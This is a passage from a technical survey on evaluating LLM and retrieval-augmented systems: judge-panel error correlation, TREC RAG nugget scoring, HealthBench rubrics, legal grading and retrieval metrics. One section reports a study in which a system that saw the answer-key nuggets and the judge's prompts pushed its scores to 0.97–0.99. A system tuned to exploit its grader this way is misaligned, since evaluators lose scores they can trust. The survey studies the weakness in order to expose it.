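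The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. Nine judges with the same individual error rates and independent mistakes would have reached about 94%. Kohli expresses the loss as an effective number of votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

Here *k* is the number of judges and $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the result is 9/4.13, or 2.18. At the same correlation, adding more judges could not raise it above 1/0.391, about 2.6.

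Using judges from different companies didn't help much. The three most strongly correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Having the judges reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points.

People often disagree about these sentence pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But this can't fully explain them, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On a second task, choosing the better of two answers, they were worth 1.99 votes. Kohli did not test short answers with references, where the number could be different.

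Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same pattern between judges of different designs. They tested two "decision models", which return only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts. On these models' most confident errors, ordinary LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other. Independent errors would have matched about half the time.

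A panel can still be useful to a team that has no human marks to show which judge is best. Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% individually, and the panel scored 4.5 points higher, about the same as the best judge's 71.8%. Panels also help when the judges are biased in different directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found, in a separate test where models rated the tone of sentences, that averaging three different judges reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third.

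Feng and colleagues point out that voting cannot remove a mistake that all the judges share, such as rejecting a correct answer that is missing from the reference list. Kohli's nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. A team that has a person check only the split votes will miss all such errors, so the person should also check some of the unanimous verdicts.

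## The TREC retrieval-augmented generation track: grading long answers fact by fact

A judge can give a trivia answer a single verdict because the question asks for one fact. Suppose a customer asks the help assistant how to move a company of 80 people to SSO. A good reply takes several paragraphs, and "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't describe it well. The reply might give four steps correctly and leave out a fifth. It might include every step along with paragraphs the customer doesn't need. Or it might be just as good as the reference but explain the setup through Google instead of Microsoft.

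*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (Xian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows how poorly grading against a single reference text can work. The study compared people's ratings of 2,079 long answers from seven models with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order. ROUGE-L's correlation with the human ratings was 0.56 on factual questions written from Wikipedia pages, 0.11 on ambiguous factual questions and −0.08 on open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers. GPT-4 as a judge reached 0.83 on the open-ended questions. A more fine-grained version of the judge did slightly worse on the Wikipedia questions and better on the other two sets.

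An older solution is to replace the reference text with a list of nuggets, the separate facts that a good answer should contain. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduced this method in 2003. TREC revived it in 2024 for its retrieval-augmented generation track, in which research teams answer the same questions. This time, language models did much of the grading.

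### From documents to a score

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe the 2024 edition. Teams answered 301 questions from Bing's search logs in at most 400 words each, drawing on 113 million web passages. One of the questions asks how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The automatic version of the method has five steps:

1. The organisers pool the passages that the teams' retrievers ranked highest. A prompted language model called UMBRELA grades how relevant each one is to the question.
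2. GPT-4o reads the passages graded at least "related" and keeps revising a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential. The 20 most important nuggets stay on the list.
4. For each answer, GPT-4o marks every nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported. The answer may use completely different words from the nugget.
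5. A program computes the score for each question and averages the scores for each system.

Here are five of the nuggets for the question about African rulers, with GPT-4o's marks for one answer:

| Nugget | Label | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| They captured people and sold them to Europeans | Vital | Supported |
| They waged wars to capture more people | Vital | Missing |
| They exchanged slaves for firearms | Vital | Partly supported |
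| The trade could not have grown so large without them | Vital | Supported |
| The trade increased slavery within Africa | Okay | Partly supported |

The track's main score counts only vital nuggets and gives no credit for partial support:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets supported}}{\text{vital nuggets}} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.50$$

The same calculation over all five nuggets gives 2/5, or 0.40. If partial support counted as half a point, the two scores would be 0.63 and 0.60.

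An answer's score depends on the list of nuggets as well as the marking. Pradeep and colleagues also show five nuggets from a list that NIST's assessors edited for the same question. Only one is vital, that the rulers sold slaves to European traders, and the answer contains it. The other four are rated "okay", and the assessor marked them all as missing. On these five nuggets, the answer scores 1.00 on the vital measure and 0.20 overall. Full lists average 14 to 19 nuggets, so differences this large should be less common in practice.

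### Do models mark nuggets as people do?

NIST's assessors marked answers from 45 systems on 56 questions. For 36 questions they edited nuggets that GPT-4o had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For the other 20 they wrote the nuggets themselves, which took about two and a half hours.

Pradeep and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of systems using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, two rankings disagree on the order of a fraction (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs. The fully automatic ranking had a tau of 0.89 with the ranking from edited nuggets and 0.73 with the ranking from nuggets that people wrote, so about 6% and 14% of pairs were reversed. Part of this difference arises because the second comparison used fewer questions.

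Agreement was much worse on single questions. The average tau was between 0.36 and 0.54, so people and the automatic method disagreed about which of two answers was better roughly a quarter to a third of the time. Pradeep and colleagues say the automatic method isn't good enough for finding faults in individual answers.

Agreement improved when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only did the marking, with the average tau on single questions rising from 0.49 to 0.66. This division of labor also suits a company's budget, because people prepare each list only once, while every new version of the application needs marking again.

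Partial support caused much of the disagreement. On the edited nuggets, people marked 35.6% as supported and 6.6% as partly supported, while GPT-4o marked 27.2% and 18.7%. GPT-4o looks about 8 percentage points harsher under the strict score, which treats partial support as a failure. With half credit, the difference would shrink to about 2 points. Half credit isn't always deserved, though. The answer "SSO needs a paid plan" partly supports the nugget "SSO needs the Business plan", but a customer who relies on it may buy the wrong plan.

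The 2025 edition used longer questions, called narratives. One, for example, asks about athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business in sport, and about how equipment and training are changing. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the 22 narratives that NIST's assessors judged. The rankings by vital score again agreed best when only the marking was automatic, and worst when models also judged which passages were relevant.

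The direction of the error changed, however. Assessors and GPT-4.1 both marked 20 systems' answers using the same edited nuggets. GPT-4.1 gave every system a higher vital score than the assessors did, with an average of 34% compared with 25%. It gave the assessors' top-ranked system 48%, compared with their 39%. That system ranked fifth when models also wrote the nuggets.

In 2026 the error could go the other way again. Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, report that their system covered 46.1% of the vital nuggets in the manual evaluation but only 7.7% in the automatic one. We can't tell from one system whether the nuggets or the marking caused the gap. But a team should not read an automatic score as the true share of facts covered, or assume that last year's correction still applies.

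A high nugget score also doesn't mean that people will prefer an answer. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems entered in the 2026 edition's side-by-side human comparisons, one built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one on the open-weight model GLM-5. On 17 narratives, assessors compared the answers as a whole and preferred the GLM-5 system, although its automatically measured coverage was lower. On 25 other narratives, assessors used nuggets as a guide and preferred the GPT-5.6 system. The two groups of narratives were different, so the instructions may not explain the whole reversal. Still, people with a list of facts in front of them plausibly care more about completeness. The GLM-5 system's answers were also shorter, averaging 754 words compared with 937 for the GPT-5.6 system.

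### The charge of circularity

Critics of the automatic method object that the same kind of model can write the answers, choose the facts and do the marking. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) criticise the first step, in which UMBRELA grades the passages. The organisers had concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace human ones for comparing whole systems, with a tau of 0.89. Clarke and Dietz found that tau fell to 0.51 among the 20 best systems, which are the ones researchers most want to compare.

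This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because agreement nearly always falls when the systems are close together, and people had judged only 27 questions. A fairer comparison would show how well two groups of human assessors agree on the same 20 systems. A deliberate attack provides more convincing evidence. A team that included Clarke used a language model's relevance judgments to order its system's passages, and the system ranked 5th by the automatic judgments but 28th by the human ones.

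In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a system could raise its score by seeing the nuggets in advance. They built a system that lists nuggets first and then writes a report to cover them. They tested it on 19 report requests from another TREC collection, for which people had written all the nuggets without a language model. When the system received the actual nuggets, its nugget recall rose by 44% to 59%. When they also used the judge's own prompts to filter its sentences, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. The researchers compared the basic and fully informed systems' reports on one topic and could not agree on which had more relevant facts.

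These near-perfect scores show the worst case, in which a system has the answer key. The more realistic danger is that a system guesses many of the nuggets because a similar model wrote them. Dietz and colleagues give examples of correct guesses even for human-written nuggets, and expect more when a model writes the first draft.

Editing a draft may not remove this problem. Dietz (2026) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that people who see a model's proposal first tend to approve it. In Dietz's prototype, an expert first highlights useful passages in anonymous answers or writes notes. A model then turns each note into a clear nugget and finds it in other answers, but it can't propose what matters. The idea is sensible, but Dietz reports no measurements of whether it gives better scores.

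The organisers have a partial answer to this. Pradeep and colleagues say that the assessors at NIST spent about an hour editing per question, which suggests that they were thinking carefully and not just approving drafts. But they add that the drafts may have influenced the assessors, which could explain why the automatic ranking agreed better with edited nuggets than with nuggets that people wrote from scratch. For 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues used several companies' models to judge relevance and write nuggets, and kept human assessors for part of the work. They maintain that automatic relevance judgments can reliably replace human ones for comparing whole systems. That may be right for systems that weren't built with the grader in mind, but it doesn't answer the objection about systems that were. TREC Auto-Judge, a 2026 task in which participants try to predict systems' scores automatically,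 is meant to expose such weaknesses.

A company can create the same problem by accident if it uses one model both to plan the help assistant's replies and to write the nuggets, because the assistant will then tend to cover exactly the facts on the list.

### HealthBench: weights and penalties

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, also divides a long answer into separate judgments, but physicians wrote its criteria and gave them different weights. It has 5,000 conversations about health, and 262 physicians helped write the rubrics. A criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. The score is

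$$\frac{\text{sum of the points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive points available}}$$

A rubric of this kind for the customer who wants to set up SSO might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Says that SSO needs the Business plan or higher | 10 | Yes |
| Tells the administrator to verify the company's domain first | 7 | Yes |
| Warns that old passwords will stop working | 5 | No |
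| Suggests testing with one account | 3 | Yes |
| Says that SSO works on the free plan | −8 | Yes |

The reply earns 10 + 7 + 3 − 8 = 12 of 25 points, or 48%. Without the last criterion, it would get 80%. Equal weights would not reflect how much more the plan matters than the suggestion to test with one account. The exact weights are a matter of judgment, though, and a different physician or support agent might choose others.

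HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to judge whether a reply meets each criterion. In OpenAI's own tests, this grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. But physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, so the result only shows that the grader is a reasonable substitute for one physician. It doesn't show that the grader's individual verdicts are reliable.

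Later results support this caution. Rao and Callison-Burch tested three LLM judges and two decision models, one from TypeSafe and one from Perplexity, on a sample of HealthBench's criteria. The models' verdicts matched the majority of the human raters on 70% to 80% of the criteria. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. This and the study's other main conclusions held with more reasoning, more expensive models or the whole rubric at once. Because perhaps one verdict in four is in dispute, the score for a single reply can easily be wrong, even if the average over thousands of replies is useful.

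Results from other medical applications are mixed. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. Where researchers had compared the LLM judge with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied widely by task.

### Legal answers and the right to be right differently

The problem of alternative answers is most acute in law exams, where two students can reach opposite conclusions and both deserve a good mark. In *SoK*, a review of ways to grade open-ended legal answers, Nagl (2026) finds that writing a rubric for the particular task does the most to bring an LLM judge closer to human graders. With general criteria such as "applies the law accurately", the judge has to work out what the right answer contains.

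It is harder to say how closely the judge matches human graders, because studies compare it with different human standards and rarely report how well the graders agree with each other. Human graders often agree poorly. When 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 German practice exams without a points scheme, the highest and lowest marks for the same exam differed by an average of 6.5 points on a scale from 0 to 18. In a study of 17 American law professors, a single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A judge that agrees poorly with one professor might therefore agree quite well with the average of all 17.

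German examination law doesn't allow an examiner to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the expected one. It also forbids penalising the same mistake twice, so if a student wrongly decides that a contract is valid, the examiner has to judge the later steps as if it were valid. Nagl found no study that tested an automatic grader on either rule, and considers this the main gap in the evidence. Nagl therefore supports using rubric judges for practice feedback, for benchmarks and to assist examiners, but not to replace examiners when the mark counts.

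The review also found a case where comparing answers in pairs, a simpler method than rubric scoring, better recovered attorneys' ranking of answers of three quality levels. Nagl still prefers rubrics because a student can see which criterion failed and challenge it.

The same approach works for the help assistant. If customers can set up SSO through Google or Microsoft, the rubric should list the steps for each separately, and the grader should mark a reply against the steps for the provider it covers. A reply that covers the wrong provider should lose points for that mistake once, not again for every step that follows from it.

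### Where lists of facts still fail

A nugget list can leave out valid points. TREC's nuggets come only from passages that the pooled systems found and that a person or model judged relevant. An answer gets no credit for a true and important fact from elsewhere. Longer lists help, but people can't foresee every good answer. A team can ask the judge to pick out statements that match no nugget, and have a person read them for a sample of answers. The team then adds any useful ones to the list and grades every version of the application again.

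The judge can also give credit for a fact that the answer contradicts elsewhere. The reply in the SSO example correctly says that customers need the Business plan, but later says that the free plan includes SSO. A judge looking for the first fact will find it. TREC's three marks have no option for a contradiction, and asking for a supporting quotation doesn't help, because the quotation would be genuine. The prompt should tell the judge to check the whole answer for anything that conflicts with the nugget before giving credit.

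A bigger gap is that the scores don't penalize false additions. Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge that the scores measure only recall, the share of the listed facts that an answer contains. An answer with all the listed facts and five invented ones therefore scores the same as one with the listed facts alone. TREC separately checks whether the cited passages support each sentence, but this measures faithfulness to the passages, which can themselves be wrong.

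A system can also raise its recall by writing as much as possible. Irankhah and colleagues' system used an average of 996 of the 1,024 words allowed in 2026, and they concede that its answers could read as lists of facts with weak transitions. To counter this, Dietz and colleagues use nugget density, the number of nuggets covered per sentence. An answer that covers four nuggets in 4 sentences has a density of 1, while one that takes 16 sentences has a density of 0.25. This measure catches padding, but it doesn't distinguish a useful extra warning from an invented feature.

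Penalties deal with false additions more directly. Examples are HealthBench's negative points and the "avoid" nuggets in Dietz's prototype, which mark content that an answer should not contain. Both catch only mistakes that somebody expected. To catch the others, a person or a judge with current documentation has to check the answer's remaining claims. The team should report the number of false claims next to the completeness score, since adding another true fact doesn't make up for telling a customer to buy the wrong plan.

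Finally, people may write criteria to suit the grader. Rao and Callison-Burch note that HealthBench's developers refined its criteria for their model grader. Dietz's prototype encourages something similar by showing the expert which answers the judge would match to a nugget before the expert saves it. Adapting criteria is reasonable when it replaces a vague one like "explains the setup well" with "tells the administrator to verify the domain first". It becomes harmful if a team drops a criterion such as "doesn't alarm the patient unnecessarily" because the judge can't mark it consistently.

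Dietz also lets experts change the weights after seeing how the systems rank, to check that the ranking fits their own impression. An expert who adjusts the weights until a favorite system wins learns nothing from the evaluation. A team can guard against this by using one set of answers to settle the wording and weights, and another to report scores. Important criteria that the judge can't mark should stay in the rubric, with a person marking them on a sample.

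## Changing only the retriever: retrieval scores against final answers

An answer can lack a fact because the retriever never found it or because the model left it out. The system that Irankhah and colleagues entered in TREC 2026 mostly had the second problem. By human judgment, the documents it retrieved contained about 91% of the listed facts, while its answers covered only 46% of the vital ones. The two figures weight the facts differently and come from slightly different sets of documents, but the gap is too wide for these differences to explain.

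Developers often score the retriever by itself because this is quick and doesn't require grading any answers. Researchers test how well this score predicts the quality of the final answers by changing only the retriever.

### Recall, precision and nDCG

Suppose the help pages contain three passages that are relevant to a customer's question about setting up SSO. The retriever returns these five passages:

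| Rank | Passage | Relevant? | Weight of this rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resetting a password | No | 1.00 |
| 2 | Verifying your company's domain | Yes | 0.63 |
| 3 | Paying by invoice | No | 0.50 |
| 4 | Connecting a login provider | Yes | 0.43 |
| 5 | Deleting an account | No | 0.39 |

Recall at *k* is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the first *k* results. Here recall at 5 is 2/3, or 0.67. Precision at *k* is the share of the first *k* results that are relevant. Here precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.40.

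Normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also takes account of the order. *PAR²-RAG* (2026) gives the usual formula, in which *w*<sub>i</sub> is the weight of rank *i* and *g*<sub>i</sub> is the relevance grade of the passage there:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+i)}$$

$$\text{DCG@}k = w_1(2^{g_1} - 1) + w_2(2^{g_2} - 1) + \dots + w_k(2^{g_k} - 1)$$

$$\text{nDCG@}k = \frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{DCG@}k \text{ of the best possible order}}$$

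If the grades are only 0 and 1, each relevant passage adds the weight of its rank. The list above has a DCG of 0.63 + 0.43 = 1.06. The best possible list starts with all three relevant passages and has a DCG of 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 = 2.13, so nDCG is 0.50. Moving the list's two relevant passages to the top would raise nDCG to 0.77 without changing recall or precision.

### The BrowseComp-Plus experiment

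BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find on the web. It tests agents, which are language models that decide what to search for and when to stop. Because the agents use live search engines, nobody can tell how much of a score is due to the retriever. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents.

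The researchers gave OpenAI's o3 each question along with its answer and asked it for web pages that support every clue in the question. Fourteen students then checked the pages and looked for missing evidence, and 830 questions passed. These questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. To make the search harder, the researchers added about 76 other pages per question, which they found by searching Google for parts of the question.

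The agent's search tool returns five documents at a time and shows the first 512 tokens of each. GPT-4.1 then compares the agent's final answer with the reference. Of the five retrievers, BM25 is an older method that matches keywords and gives rare words more weight, and the other four compare vectors. This table shows each retriever's score when the whole question is the search query, and the accuracy of two agents that used it. Search-R1 is a Qwen model trained further to use a search tool.

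| Retriever | Recall at 5 | nDCG at 10 | Accuracy of Qwen3-32B | Accuracy of Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.2% | 0.016 | 3.5% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 6.2% | 0.080 | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 4B | 9.8% | 0.140 | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| ReasonIR 8B | 12.2% | 0.168 | 9.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 14.5% | 0.203 | 10.4% | 10.4% |

For both agents, the retrieval scores correctly rank the five retrievers by answer quality. They are much less reliable for predicting how good the answers will be, as the results for stronger agents show. Each cell in the next table gives the figure with BM25, then with Qwen3-Embedding 8B. "Evidence found" is the share of the evidence documents that the agent retrieved across all its searches.

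| Agent | Accuracy | Evidence found | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 61.7% → 79.0% | 23.2 → 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 56.6% → 73.2% | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 23.0% → 50.8% | 11.2 → 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 16.4% → 36.9% | 10.4 → 8.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% → 28.7% | 22.8% → 35.3% | 7.4 → 6.0 |

Replacing BM25 with a retriever that has twelve times its recall multiplied GPT-4.1's accuracy by 2.4 but GPT-5's by only 1.25. GPT-5 with BM25 was also much more accurate than Claude Opus 4 with the better retriever.

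Chen and colleagues also gave two models all the evidence documents without requiring them to search. GPT-4.1 then answered 93.5% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-32B 83.3%, so most of their failures in the main experiment came from not finding the evidence. The retriever was only part of the cause, because Qwen3-32B made fewer than one search per question on average, even though the prompt told it to use the search tool.

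These agents are now old, but the test is still in use. *CORE* (2026), a November paper on search agents, uses all 830 questions and a version of the test with 553 million documents.

### How well retrieval scores predict answers

In an influential early paper, *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) found that retrieval scores only weakly tracked the marks for the final answers. With BM25 on Natural Questions, Kendall's tau between nDCG and the answer marks was 0.18 using the test's own relevance labels, 0.05 when a language model assigned the labels, and 0.36 when every passage that contained the reference answer counted as relevant.

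Their alternative, eRAG, gives the answering model one retrieved passage at a time, marks the answer, and uses the mark as that passage's relevance label. With these labels, tau rose to 0.51.

The supplied labels probably did poorly partly because of how Salemi and Zamani used them. The labels covered whole documents, but the researchers cut the documents into passages of up to 100 words and counted every passage from a relevant document as relevant. Many of those passages can't have helped the model answer. The model was also tiny, with 60 million parameters.

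Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, ran a similar test with six larger models and five sets of questions. For each question they drew ten different sets of five passages and had the model answer from each one. They compared each retrieval score's ranking of the passage sets with a ranking based on the answers, which put correct answers first, abstentions next and wrong answers last. The rank correlation for nDCG ranged from 0.24 to 0.75, depending on the model and the questions. For eRAG it ranged from −0.13 to 0.44, so this test did not reproduce eRAG's early advantage.

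Plain precision did better than nDCG in all 30 combinations of model and question set. This makes sense because nDCG's weights are meant for people, who read search results from the top and often stop early, while a language model receives the whole list at once.

These correlations are probably higher than a real application would show. Trappolini and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if at least one of the five passages was relevant. If none was, they marked even a right answer from the model's parametric knowledge as wrong. This rule creates some agreement between the relevance labels and the marks.

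Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance*, compared 15 retrieval setups for long answers in up to four applications. Scores that reward a retriever for finding many different facts predicted the number of facts covered in the answer better than ordinary relevance scores did. The link was weaker in applications that search repeatedly. Samuel and colleagues suggest that such scores can replace much of the expensive end-to-end testing. That seems reasonable for choosing among retrievers when completeness is the goal, but these scores don't measure false statements that the model adds.

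### Good retrieval and a wrong answer

A model can misread a passage that contains the answer. GPT-4.1 still missed 6.5% of BrowseComp-Plus questions when it had all the evidence and nothing else, and human checkers confirmed that the documents were sufficient in these cases. With the same retriever, Claude Opus 4 found 51% of the evidence and GPT-4.1 found 37%, but their accuracy was almost the same.

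The retriever may also find the right document while the application shows the model the wrong part of it. Recall still counts that document as found. In BrowseComp-Plus, the first 512 tokens of the documents contained the answer for only 86.5% of the questions. When GPT-4.1 could also open whole documents, its accuracy rose from 35.4% to 43.6%.

A retriever can return several relevant passages and still miss one that the answer needs. Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest plan that has SSO and allows 80 users. One passage lists the plans with SSO and another lists the user limits, and neither is enough by itself. The HotpotQA test consists of questions like this. Irankhah and Arif (2026) found in *RAGFlip* that BM25's first ten results included at least one relevant passage for 88% of HotpotQA questions, but all the relevant passages for only 33%. A team that counts a question as covered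 when any relevant passage is retrieved will greatly overestimate its retriever.

Extra passages can distract the model. Trappolini and colleagues measured how distracting an irrelevant passage is by giving the model only that passage and seeing how likely it was to answer instead of abstaining. They then gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones, so recall and precision were the same whether the irrelevant passages were weakly or strongly distracting. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 90.3% with weak distractors to 83.5% with strong ones, and the other models lost between 5 and 9 points.

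Strong distractors look like answers. For a question about SSO on the Business plan, a passage about SSO on the Enterprise plan is more likely to mislead the model than one about passwords, and a good retriever is more likely to return it. Trappolini and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing five passages from 25, both of which put relevant passages first. Filling the remaining places with the least distracting passages cut Llama 70B's wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%, mostly by helping it to abstain when no passage was relevant.

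### Poor retrieval and a right answer

A model that already knows the answer doesn't need the retriever, as Gemini 3 Pro's 72% on SimpleQA Verified without documents suggests. A team can measure how often its model answers correctly from parametric knowledge or luck by running the test set with the retriever switched off.

A passage without a relevance label may also answer the question. If the company labeled only its pricing page as relevant to the SSO question, a retriever that returns a release note with the same fact gets no credit. Large collections always contain such passages. Chen and colleagues made the BrowseComp-Plus collection nearly 100 times larger by adding millions of web documents. Nobody had labeled the new documents, so all of them counted as irrelevant, and the best retriever's recall at 5 fell from 14.5% to 11.6%.

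Missing labels may explain some of that drop, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. But Qwen3-32B's accuracy with this retriever also fell, from 10.4% to 7.1%, so the new documents probably did make it harder for the model to answer correctly. When a retrieval score falls and accuracy does not, missing labels are a more likely explanation, and a person should read what the retriever returned.

Finally, an agent can search again after a poor first result. The top five BM25 results for a full BrowseComp-Plus question contain about 1% of the evidence, but GPT-5 found 62% by writing its own queries and searching 23 times. *Am I on the Right Track?* (2025) found that the predicted quality of an agent's first search correlated positively with the quality of its final answer, but accounted for only part of it. Extra searches take time and money, so a better retriever that reduces them can be worth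 having even if accuracy stays the same.

### Questions that get worse after an upgrade

A better average can hide losses on questions the old retriever handled. Irankhah and Arif replaced BM25 with three newer retrievers and compared the results question by question. The table shows the results for one of them, E5. A question counts as covered if at least one relevant passage is among the first ten results. FiQA is a set of financial questions.

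| Question set | Questions | Covered by BM25 | Covered by E5 | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 3,452 | 1,600 | 2,959 | 1,422 | 63 |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | 6,484 | 7,073 | 745 | 156 |
| FiQA | 648 | 306 | 433 | 165 | 38 |

E5 did better than BM25 on every set, although its training included Natural Questions, which inflates its score there. E5 found no relevant passage for 2.4% of the HotpotQA questions where BM25 had found at least one, and for 12.4% of those in FiQA. If a question counts as covered only when every relevant passage is retrieved, the HotpotQA figure rises to 12.3%.

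Irankhah and Arif tested whether correct answers became wrong when a new retriever lost a passage that BM25 had found. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the affected HotpotQA questions from each retriever's results. The three new retrievers produced 424 losses. In 345 of these, the model was already wrong with BM25's passages. In the other 79 it had been right, and nearly all of those answers (76) became wrong with the new retriever's passages. Irankhah and Arif used a small model and marked its answers with a containment rule, so a stronger application would probably have more correct answers at risk.

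Mixing the two retrievers' results reduces the losses. When Irankhah and Arif filled the ten places alternately from E5 and BM25, losses on HotpotQA fell from 156 to 37 and the net gain rose from 589 questions to 671. On Natural Questions, losses fell from 63 to 32, but the net gain also fell, from 1,359 to 1,205. A company might accept the smaller gain if its customers rely on the answers that are already correct.

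### What an accuracy of 72% leaves out

Suppose the help assistant answers 72 of 100 test questions correctly. For each question, someone reads the current reference answer and all the retrieved passages, then decides whether the passages together are enough to reach that answer. This takes one judgment per question and avoids the problem of unlabeled passages.

| Retrieved evidence | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Total |
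|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 60 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Insufficient | 12 | 6 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 6 | 22 | 100 |

One in six of the correct answers had too little evidence behind it. The wrong answers also have two different causes, which need different repairs:

| Evidence and answer | Questions | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient, correct | 60 | None; keep these questions to test the next version |
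| Sufficient, wrong | 10 | Leave the retriever alone; remove distracting passages, fix broken tables or try a model that reads better |
| Insufficient, correct | 12 | Improve retrieval anyway, since the model's memory will fail when the product changes |
| Insufficient, declined | 6 | Find the missing passage, or write it if no help page has the answer |
| Insufficient, wrong | 12 | Find the missing passage, and make the assistant decline when it has too little evidence |

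The table also gives a rough limit for each repair. The assistant answers 60 of 70 questions correctly when it has enough evidence. If it had enough evidence for all 100 and answered them at the same rate, its accuracy would be about 86%. If it read perfectly but the retriever stayed the same, accuracy would be 82%. Improving the retriever is therefore the more promising repair, though the 30 questions with missing evidence may also be harder to answer.

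Suppose instead that the assistant declined whenever the evidence was insufficient. Its accuracy would fall to 60%, but it would give 10 wrong answers rather than 22. Under AA-Omniscience's penalty scoring, this is an improvement if the penalty for a wrong answer is larger than the credit for a correct one.

A different assistant could also score 72% with sufficient evidence for 95 questions. Its developers would gain almost nothing from a better retriever.

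### Scores from evaluation toolkits

Many teams have no reference answers and use a toolkit such as RAGAS or DeepEval, in which an LLM judge scores the retrieved passages and the answer. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, explain how their version of RAGAS computes four common scores:

- Context precision: the judge decides whether each retrieved passage was useful for reaching the answer. At the rank of each useful passage, a program computes precision up to that rank, then averages these values. With useful passages at ranks 2 and 4, the score is (1/2 + 2/4)/2 = 0.50. Passages below the last useful one have no effect, so the score doesn't measure how much irrelevant text the model received.
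- Context recall: the share of the statements in the reference answer that the retrieved passages support.
- Faithfulness: the judge splits the application's answer into statements and checks each one against the passages.
- Answer relevance: the judge reads the answer and writes three questions that it might be answering. The score is the average similarity between the vectors of these questions and the vector of the real question. A noncommittal answer scores zero.

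Context recall needs a reference answer, although people often describe these scores as reference-free. It also differs from recall at *k*, which counts labeled passages.

None of the four scores measures whether the answer is true. Suppose the retriever puts the old help page first and the assistant replies that only the Enterprise plan includes SSO. The page was useful for reaching that answer, so context precision is 1. It also supports the answer's only statement, so faithfulness is 1. Questions written from the answer will be about which plan has SSO, so answer relevance is high. With the January reference, context recall is also 1. The customer still gets a wrong answer, and only an up-to-date reference would reveal the problem, by lowering context recall to 0. If the assistant had said that it wasn't sure, its answer relevance would have been 0.

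*Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) shows that faithfulness is a poor measure of retrieval quality. The experiment compared five retrieval methods on 250 biomedical questions, with GPT-4o-mini writing all the answers and DeepEval scoring the results. Context precision varied from 0.67 to 0.85, but faithfulness stayed between 0.89 and 0.90. A run with no documents had the highest faithfulness, 0.98.

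Bal and Puhan explain that an answer can't contradict passages that aren't there. DeepEval apparently counts a statement as faithful unless the passages contradict it, while Rehman and colleagues require the passages to support it, so scores with the same name aren't comparable across toolkits. The experiment also can't show which retrieval method gave the most correct answers, because none of its scores compares the answers with reference answers.

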